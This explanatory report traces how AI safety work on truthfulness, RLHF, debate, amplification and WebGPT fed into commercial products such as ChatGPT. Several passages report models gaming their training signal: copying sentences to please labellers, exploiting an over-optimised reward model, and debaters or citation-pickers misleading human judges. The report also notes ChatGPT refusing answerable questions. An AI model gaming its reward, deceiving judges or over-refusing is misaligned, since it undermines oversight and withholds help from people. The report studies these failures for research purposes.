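# Truthfulness and research-assistant projects that fed general AI capabilities

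## Why safety researchers built truthful models and research assistants

Truthful language models and AI research assistants are meant to give people accurate answers or help them weigh evidence and reason. Between 2017 and 2024, AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, began several projects of this kind. One team at OpenAI trained models to write the summaries that people prefer, and another built WebGPT, a model that searches the web and cites what it finds. DeepMind built models that quote their evidence. Ought, a non-profit organisation, studied how to split hard questions into smaller ones and developed a research tool called Elicit. Commercial chatbots, search products and AI agents now use the same or closely related methods, but it is much harder to establish how far these projects led to that use.

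### How a language model learns, and why it states falsehoods

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well from the words before it. In post-training, they adjust its behaviour using far less data. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on human demonstrations of good answers, which researchers call imitation learning.

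A model learns many facts by predicting human text, but people write many false things, and a model that predicts their text well will repeat them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, which said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans use 10% of their brains. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured the problem with 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were less truthful than smaller ones.

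In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods. The training objective would reward them even with unlimited data and computing power. The paper classes most hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that are false or that the model's sources do not support, as failures to reach the objective, because a perfect predictor would not make them.

No real model is a perfect predictor, however, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that a well-trained one should still invent facts even if its training text contained no errors. Their argument turns the model into a judge. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Show the model a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

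error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is small after pretraining. Take birthdays. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no pattern reveals it, and the judge does little better than a coin toss. Twice one half is one. The term |V|/|E| hardly helps, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. So when the model does state a birthday of this kind, it will nearly always be wrong. A related bound covers facts that appear only once: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text do so, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

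Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and no points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to score well on these tests therefore teach it to guess.

Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, scores the text a model produces and adjusts the model towards text that scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argue for this approach because imitation penalises a model without regard to whether it made up a fact or chose a different synonym, whereas a human judge cares about the difference. The model can also surpass the people whose examples it started from.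 But the outcome depends on what earns a high score. Evans and colleagues describe a system that learns from clicks on headlines and may come to produce attractive falsehoods without its owner intending this. An owner who notices has little incentive to fix a system that is doing well.

These problems have shrunk since 2021. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. But when the fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its corrections.

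### Truthfulness and honesty

Researchers in this area separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues write the strict versions in logical notation:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

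In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the difference between truthfulness and honesty. A system that believes the Earth is flat is being honest if it says so. But it might say the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, and then it would be truthful without being honest.

The 2021 paper proposes truthfulness rather than honesty as the standard for practical reasons. People can check a statement against the facts without knowing what a neural network believes, or whether it believes anything. And if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. But a system that never asserts anything is perfectly truthful, so developers also have to aim for informative answers. This is one reason why work on truthfulness so easily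 became work on making models useful.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

Researchers built these projects partly in the hope of developing scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI work too long or too hard for them to check unaided. RLHF needs a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. That is easy for a summary of a short post, but it may be impossible for economic policy or the security of a large computer network. If the person approves bad outputs by mistake, the system will learn to win approval rather than to do the task well.

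Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a remedy called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in one step. The improved model helps the person with somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models trained the ordinary way on correct answers. Iterated amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a short program split the problems instead of a person, so the tests did not show whether people can divide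 up messy real tasks.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. In their example, the debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until it reaches a point simple enough to settle, rather than survey every destination and consideration.

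In a mathematical analogy, a judge with limited time who inspects a single answer can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The paper's only experiment was modest. Debating agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

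Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical question. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build long, tangled arguments that the honest side could not answer briefly, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts. Since then, some experiments on reading-comprehension questions have supported the claim and others have counted against it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed a separate theoretical flaw, that the honest side might need exponential computation to make its case.

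Research assistants fit this agenda because debate and amplification both depend on a person who can settle small claims reliably. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats Ought's programme, factored cognition, as a close relative of the two. In factored cognition, a person divides a hard task into parts that each take a manageable time. WebGPT's citations had a similar purpose, since judging whether a source supports a claim is easier than researching the claim from scratch. Nakano and colleagues also saw that a model could pick whichever references a judge would find convincing, and they suggested debate as a remedy, with models finding evidence for and against a claim.

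### The argument of "Truthful AI"

Safety researchers also hoped to improve public knowledge, and *Truthful AI* makes the fullest case for this. Evans and colleagues expected machines to produce a growing share of what people read and hear. A single system could hold millions of private conversations and tailor its falsehoods to each person. People who learned to distrust AI would be safer from deception, but they would also reject its true statements because they couldn't tell them from the false ones.

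Laws against lying offer limited help because they often depend on an intention to deceive, and it is unclear how that applies to software. The authors proposed a standard for the statements themselves, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. Some institutions would certify systems before release, and others would rule on complaints afterwards. The authors expected benefits for science, commerce and democratic decisions. They thought safety might benefit too, because people can stop a system's bad actions if it truthfully reports everything relevant it can predict about their results.

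An obvious objection is that customers prefer accurate products, so companies will supply truthfulness without any special effort. Evans and colleagues partly agree, but reply that research on truthful systems benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, that much of the benefit is general trust, and that buyers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they fail to notice. The reply is convincing for subtle or rare falsehoods. It is weaker for the plain blunders of 2021-era models, which any customer could spot and any company had reason to fix.

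The authors also worried that governments or political factions might capture the bodies that rule on truth. To reduce this risk, they suggested letting AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, and having several evaluators rather than one. Their technical suggestions were more conventional and included training on carefully chosen text, retrieving facts from reliable sources, and reinforcement learning from human judgements of truth. All three also make a better commercial assistant.

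### The people who link the projects

A small group of researchers contributed to both these ideas and the projects. The acknowledgments of *WebGPT* credit Barnes and Christiano with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models. Christiano and Amodei had written both 2018 proposals with others. Christiano also led OpenAI's summarization team, and Amodei co-authored its paper. In that paper, Stiennon and colleagues state that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods.

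Ought's board also linked these researchers. An early team page lists its members as Andreas Stuhlmüller, Christiano and Evans. By the time Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, the board consisted of Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, the other lead author of *Truthful AI* (Ought, 2023). The *WebGPT* acknowledgments thank Stuhlmüller, Evans and Cotton-Barratt for discussions. Jacob Hilton worked on both *WebGPT* and *TruthfulQA*, and William Saunders on both *WebGPT* and *Truthful AI*. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the debate proposal at OpenAI, later worked at Google DeepMind. Christiano has more recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee.

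This overlap makes the stated motives more credible, since the same people had published the reasons years earlier. It also means that the cases are not independent. If these researchers were good at picking commercially valuable problems, or worked where the largest models were, several spillovers could share one cause.

### The worry about speeding up AI

Many safety researchers want time to solve safety problems before AI becomes much more powerful. A technique that makes models more useful can shorten that time by attracting customers and investment, even if its inventors only wanted to make models safer.

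The founding proposals left room for safety methods to improve general capabilities. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for seeking better training signals, and the first is that AI could then perform new tasks. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to compete with unsafe ones. Evans asked for techniques that keep good performance on standard tests and do not make models far more costly. These aims were sensible because developers may refuse a method with a high alignment tax, the performance lost by using a safer method. But if a safety method has no such tax, a company can adopt it for profit alone. RLHF and most of the related techniques are also used in post-training. Capability improvements now come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the assessment chaired by Bengio.

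Some researchers did not see these effects as a drawback. In a section on spillovers, Evans and colleagues listed technical AI capabilities first and called the effects "broadly desirable". They reasoned that methods for keeping advanced systems truthful could help alignment, but did not weigh that benefit against faster general progress. Ought argued that building products and testing ideas is among the best ways to contribute to AI safety.

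### What counts as evidence of a spillover

A spillover is a project's effect on general AI capabilities or products outside its builders' stated purpose. If WebGPT's browsing method helped a company build an agent that books flights, that would be a spillover. WebGPT's more accurate answers to questions are not a spillover, because they were the project's purpose.

Four kinds of evidence bear on such claims. The most direct is a developer's own statement of where its work came from, as when Elicit writes that it "was born at Ought". The second is shared methods or data. Nakano and colleagues, for example, followed the summarization team's method for building reward models. The third is shared staff, who can carry unpublished know-how between projects. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang worked on both of those OpenAI projects. The fourth is evidence of what would have happened anyway, such as rival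 groups already working on the same idea. *WebGPT* cites a 2021 system that learned to answer short questions through a series of search queries.

Statements of descent, common methods and common staff show how a technique reached a product. They don't show the project's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. Suppose a company adopts a method from a safety paper, credits the paper and hires its author. The project brought the technique forward by about three months if a rival was that close to the same method, but may have brought it forward by years if nobody else was trying. The evidence would look the same in either case. A lack of such evidence also doesn't prove that a project had no effect, since another company may have read the paper and rebuilt the method with its own staff.

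Evidence about what would have happened without the project has to come from outside it, such as when others did similar work independently, how long competitors took to catch up, and whether they had lacked the idea or only the money and data to pursue it. The more a technique earns, the larger its spillover appears, but high earnings also make it more likely that someone else would soon have built it.

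## How learning to summarize led to ChatGPT

RLHF's path into a product is the easiest to follow of any technique in this history, because OpenAI described most of the steps in public. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as groundwork for harder methods. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Iterated amplification also depends on such evaluations, so there was little hope of trying it until RLHF, the simpler method, worked.

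### The models that learned to copy

The earliest experiments in training deep learning systems from human preferences, in 2017, used simulated robots and Atari video games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language. It started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Hired labellers read four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. This worked quickly for simple matters of style. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote cheerful continuations of passages from books that labellers preferred to the original model's continuations 88% of the time.

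Summarizing went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences and skip openings such as "hi" or "hello". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that only 2.5% of the sentences in the model's summaries of news articles were new, compared with 97% in summaries written by people. But copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 for the original GPT-2.

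The labellers preferred these copies to the human-written summaries, and they liked the output of a crude program that copied an article's first three sentences even more. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the message better. They had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing against copying. Copied sentences are quick to check, so labellers who wanted to work fast favoured them, and the model learned to copy.

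A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that labellers rated poorly. The text stayed fluent, but the labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until the training run had finished.

OpenAI gave two reasons for this work. One was capability, since reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that imitation does not catch. The other was safety, since training could include criteria like "don't lie" and the work was a step towards debate and amplification. Better performance was therefore part of the stated purpose as early as 2019, so it may be misleading to call all of RLHF's later usefulness a spillover.

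### How the training works

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labelling. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with individual labellers. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

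The texts were Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR", or short summary. After filtering, the team had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate these summaries. The resulting supervised model was both the starting point for RLHF and the baseline to improve on. RLHF then took three steps.

Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The team collected and published 64,832 of these judgements.

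**Fit the reward model.** The team took a copy of the supervised model and changed its last layer so that it gives a single number, a score, for a post and a summary. They trained it to minimise

loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ) ].

Here x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeller preferred, y₀ is the one the labeller rejected, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y. The reward model's parameters are θ, and E is the average over all the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

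Suppose one summary scores 2.5 and another scores 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring summary. If the labeller did prefer it, this comparison adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeller chose the other, it adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training therefore widens the gaps that agree with the labellers and narrows or reverses those that don't. Adding ten to every score would leave the gaps, and so the predictions, unchanged. The team fixed the scale by giving the human-written summaries an average score of zero.

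**Optimise the policy.** In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model they are training the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole thing, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more likely, in small steps. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ],

where π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised model, and β is a number the researchers choose. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the last term is usually called the KL penalty.

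If β is 0.5 and the policy is four times as likely as the supervised model to write a summary that scores 2, the penalty is 0.5 × log 4, about 0.69, and the reward falls to 1.31. The penalty stops the policy from always writing the same kind of thing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, the only ones it can be trusted to score.

A perfect optimiser of this reward would multiply each summary's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. With β at 0.5, if one summary scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², about 7.4. As β shrinks, this factor grows very fast, and so does the damage if the score is wrong.

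### What human feedback achieved

Feedback training improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times larger.

Length explains some of this, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the limit. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, adjusting for length lowered the preference rate for the larger feedback model (6.7 billion parameters) from 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

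The models also did well on news articles, although they had learned to summarize only from Reddit posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. This suggested that feedback on one narrow task could teach a model something more general.

A sceptic could say that the contest was unfair. The feedback models had learned from thousands of hours of careful judgements, and the supervised models had only whatever Reddit users had typed under their posts. Stiennon and colleagues admitted that they could not afford the proper comparison, which would have used an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. (The book-summarization project made that comparison the next year.)

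They also tested the effect of optimising too hard against the reward model. As they weakened the KL penalty, summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries that people liked less. In one example, a 28-year-old asks Reddit whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in an obscene plea for a change of policy. The reward model scored such text highly because the comparisons it was trained on contained nothing like it. It had subtler faults too. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

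The paper's safety motive was the concern that models' future mistakes would "become more subtle and safety-critical" than an invented fact in a summary. But Stiennon and colleagues also called their techniques generic, named dialogue and question answering among the possible uses, and warned that the same methods could make models more manipulative or put people out of work.

### Books as a test of oversight

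A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, but a novel takes much longer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used whole books to test whether people could supervise a task too long for them to check directly. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the project as a step towards solving the alignment problem.

The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. So a simple program split each book into pieces. The model summarized each piece, then summarized the summaries, repeating this until it had a single summary of the book. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model was given at that step. If they had needed to read the whole book for every judgement, the data would have cost more than 50 times as much. This method is a form of iterated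 amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and the model was trained at each step with RLHF.

Readers gave the best model's summaries of 40 popular books published in 2020 a 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time, but on average the summaries were much worse than human ones. They tended to read like lists of events. Some errors came from splitting up the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. Training on the higher levels of the process, where the model summarizes summaries, did not improve results.

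The more lasting result came from short passages, where the team finally compared feedback and imitation fairly, using the same trained labellers to produce both kinds of data. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations, but 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison also took a third as long to make as a demonstration. So once imitation had made the model reasonably good, labellers' time was better spent on comparisons than on more demonstrations, at least for summaries.

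On the Alignment Forum, a member of the *Summarizing books with human feedback* project called it a first experiment in recursive oversight, but thought that applying a model with such a short memory to books was "more about capabilities than alignment". The project's results were similarly split, since its oversight method only partly worked, while its evidence for RLHF was useful to anyone who wanted a better model.

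### From summaries to instructions

GPT-3 continued whatever text it was given, which often didn't help users who wanted an answer. OpenAI's Jan Leike gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might reply with requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if completing a list on a web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

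*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the summarization method to nearly everything customers asked for, producing InstructGPT. Ouyang and Wu had both worked on the Reddit and book projects, and Christiano was again a co-author. Most of the requests came from users of OpenAI's API, through which businesses and programmers paid to use its models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons with little extra reading.

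The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At every size, labellers liked the RLHF models best, then models trained on demonstrations, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and plain GPT-3 least. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

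The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in aligning existing models was, at the time, more cost-effective than training larger ones. They meant this as an argument for alignment research, but it applies equally to a company that only wants to sell more.

RLHF did have an alignment tax at first. The models got worse at some academic tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. To reduce the loss, the researchers mixed some ordinary pretraining back in, adding to the objective the term

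γ E[ log π_RL(x) ],

where x is now a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data and γ sets how much the term counts. This rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. It removed most of the losses, and on one test of common sense the model overtook GPT-3.

### Did it make the models more truthful?

InstructGPT was somewhat more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the user's text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations as well as human comparisons, and GPT-3 on neither, so this difference does not isolate the effect of the comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gains were small, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the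 test's creators, pointed out to the InstructGPT team that the automatic scoring overstated the improvement.

The labellers' instructions help explain why the gains were modest. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers put helpfulness first during training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT also accepted false premises in questions, and it could hedge at length when a simple answer was available. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had asked labellers to reward humility. As with the copied summaries of 2019, the model had learned a habit that resembled the quality the researchers wanted.

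### What customers actually received

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. Customers had been able to use an early version since January 2021. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presented the change as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

For most of 2022, the models that customers knew as InstructGPT had not been through reinforcement learning. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement mentioned a "slightly different training method", but few people noticed it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected its author's mistaken belief that text-davinci-002 used RLHF, and readers added details from OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI had trained both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers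 had rated 7 out of 7. Leike said that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. Some of these may have been trained with RLHF, in which case the later models learned from it indirectly.

So models trained using human ratings reached customers well before models trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model. The first of these API models to use the full method, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

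Meanwhile, other groups were teaching models to follow instructions without human preferences. Two of these efforts, FLAN and T0, rewrote academic datasets as instructions and trained models to imitate the answers. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each dataset, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Labellers also slightly preferred the InstructGPT variant trained only on demonstrations to the FLAN and T0 models, so a good part of the advantage came from the prompts. More than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and academic datasets contain little of that. The test used prompts from the same customers, which favoured InstructGPT. But the product had to handle those prompts too, and a rival without such customers would have found them hard to copy.

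### What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI added these to the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and fine-tuned ChatGPT against it with PPO. The acknowledgments include Ouyang, Leike and Ryan Lowe from the InstructGPT team, and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT.

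But ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in several other ways. It started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, it had learned from conversations, and anyone could use it for free on a web page. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is a better way to see what RLHF added, since both were API models without a chat window. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* made this comparison, but its test was small. Scale had also supplied the human feedback for the newer model and had an interest in making it look good, and the two models may have differed in more than their training method.

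Scale asked both models to sort 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, the imitation-trained model was slightly more accurate (91.6% against 87.2%). Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than its predecessor's, and about the same as its predecessor's with examples. The RLHF model was also much better at rhyme and metre. But its summaries were about 65% longer, and when asked for a single sentence it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for its predecessor.

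This pattern suggests that RLHF mainly made the model's abilities easier to use. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* similarly quotes Leike as saying that text-davinci-003 got higher preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable". An expert who knew how to write a prompt with examples gained little on the Yelp task, but someone who just typed a question, as most people who tried ChatGPT did, gained a lot. The free chat window and RLHF therefore made each other more valuable, so one cannot simply divide the credit between them.

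The question-and-answer format owes less to RLHF. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on these methods, attributes it to supervised training on instructions. The model text-davinci-003 also had RLHF, but its release to API users drew far less attention than ChatGPT's release. The team at OpenAI did not expect the chat format to do so well. According to *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), they saw chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents and debated launching a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, a co-founder who had worked on InstructGPT, argued for keeping the product broad.

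In an exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano later wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF, and a critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic's claim is wrong as stated, because ChatGPT also had a newer base model, a conversational format and free access. But Christiano's "nearly" understates the difference RLHF made. Its advantage shows up mostly when users give no examples, which may be decisive for a mass product even if it seems small to a researcher.

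ChatGPT also inherited the weaknesses of the summarization work. OpenAI blamed its wordiness on over-optimization and on trainers who preferred longer answers, citing the 2020 paper. The company also said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. RLHF had produced a chatbot that people liked to use, but it still largely lacked the honesty that the method's inventors hoped to train for.

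### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this change. In 2022 and 2023, the standard method was InstructGPT's sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, developers who published their methods, such as Meta with Llama 3, often used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO to train the policy on preferences, while companies that kept their methods private used many rounds of RLHF.

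DPO relies on the formula for the perfect optimiser given earlier. If the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then one can read the score back from how much the policy has raised that probability:

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on x,

where π is now the policy. Subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt and the last term cancels. The developer can put this gap straight into the loss for the reward model and train the policy on human comparisons directly, without PPO. What remains is the original idea of learning from which of two answers a person prefers.

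In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, developers put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Lambert and Timbers describe a further change in 2026, in which developers train many specialist models and then teach a single model to match them on text it has written itself. When ChatGPT came out, human preferences accounted for most of the reinforcement learning in a leading model. They no longer do, but they are still useful where no program can check the answer, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful.

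## How WebGPT learned to browse and cite

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so it makes a model more truthful only if people can tell which answers are true. WebGPT, which OpenAI announced in December 2021, was an attempt to make that easier. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to look things up on the web and to cite passages from the pages it had read, so that labellers could check its answers.

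### One question, step by step

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the team built a web browser that works entirely in text. At each step, a program gives the model a written summary of the browser's state, and the model replies with one command. One of the paper's examples is the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" Partway through, the summary contains:

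- the question
- one passage the model has already quoted, from a blog about birds, on crows and their relatives being the only animals known to give gifts to humans
- the model's four actions so far: it searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", clicked on the blog, quoted the passage and went back
- the text now on the screen, which is the list of search results again
- the number of actions left, 96

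This summary is the model's only memory. Each step starts afresh, so the model loses anything it read but did not quote.

The model can search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, jump to the top, go back or quote a passage. It can also stop browsing, either to answer the question or to label it nonsensical or controversial and give no answer. An invalid command has no effect but still uses up an action.

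The quote command matters most for truthfulness. The program accepts a quotation only if the quoted words appear on the current page, and it records the page's title and domain name with them. This prevents the model from inventing a source, though it can still misuse one.

The model browses until it ends the session, runs out of actions or has collected as much quoted text as the program allows. If it has collected at least one quotation, the program then shows it the question and the quotations, and the model writes an answer with numbered citations.

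The paper includes a complete answer to another question, why people consider certain words "bad". WebGPT collected three passages from Vermont Public Radio, one from a university news site and one from a language-learning company. Its answer cited only the radio station and stayed close to the station's wording, including the remark that each word has a different history. The model mostly selected and rearranged source text, as the researchers wanted.

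### The training data and how labellers judged answers

GPT-3 could not use this browser without further training because it had not learned the commands. Nakano and colleagues hired people to answer questions with a graphical version of the browser and recorded their actions. They collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the work took over 5,000 hours in total. Fifty-six contractors took part, and the five most productive supplied about half of the data. The team later published 19,578 of the comparisons, which other developers could use to train their own reward models.

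The researchers told labellers not to investigate whether an answer was true. Instead, labellers rated how trustworthy its sources were and marked how well each claim was supported. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. In their overall verdict, labellers were to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and only then to whether it dealt with the question. (InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first during training.)

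To check whether a passage supports a claim, labellers need only the passage and the claim. Rules for this are also easier to write than rules for checking whether the claim is true, so labellers agree more often and the reward model gets cleaner data. The team suspected that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because labellers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations without references.

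Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, classed WebGPT as scalable oversight in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an article based on an interview with him. But he thought most of the project's benefit was practice at aligning models.

WebGPT's training used only the labellers' final verdict of better, worse or equal, so it contained no signal about which sentences lacked support. The researchers tried having the reward model predict some of the labellers' other marks, but this did not make it significantly more accurate.

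### Why choosing among 64 answers beat reinforcement learning

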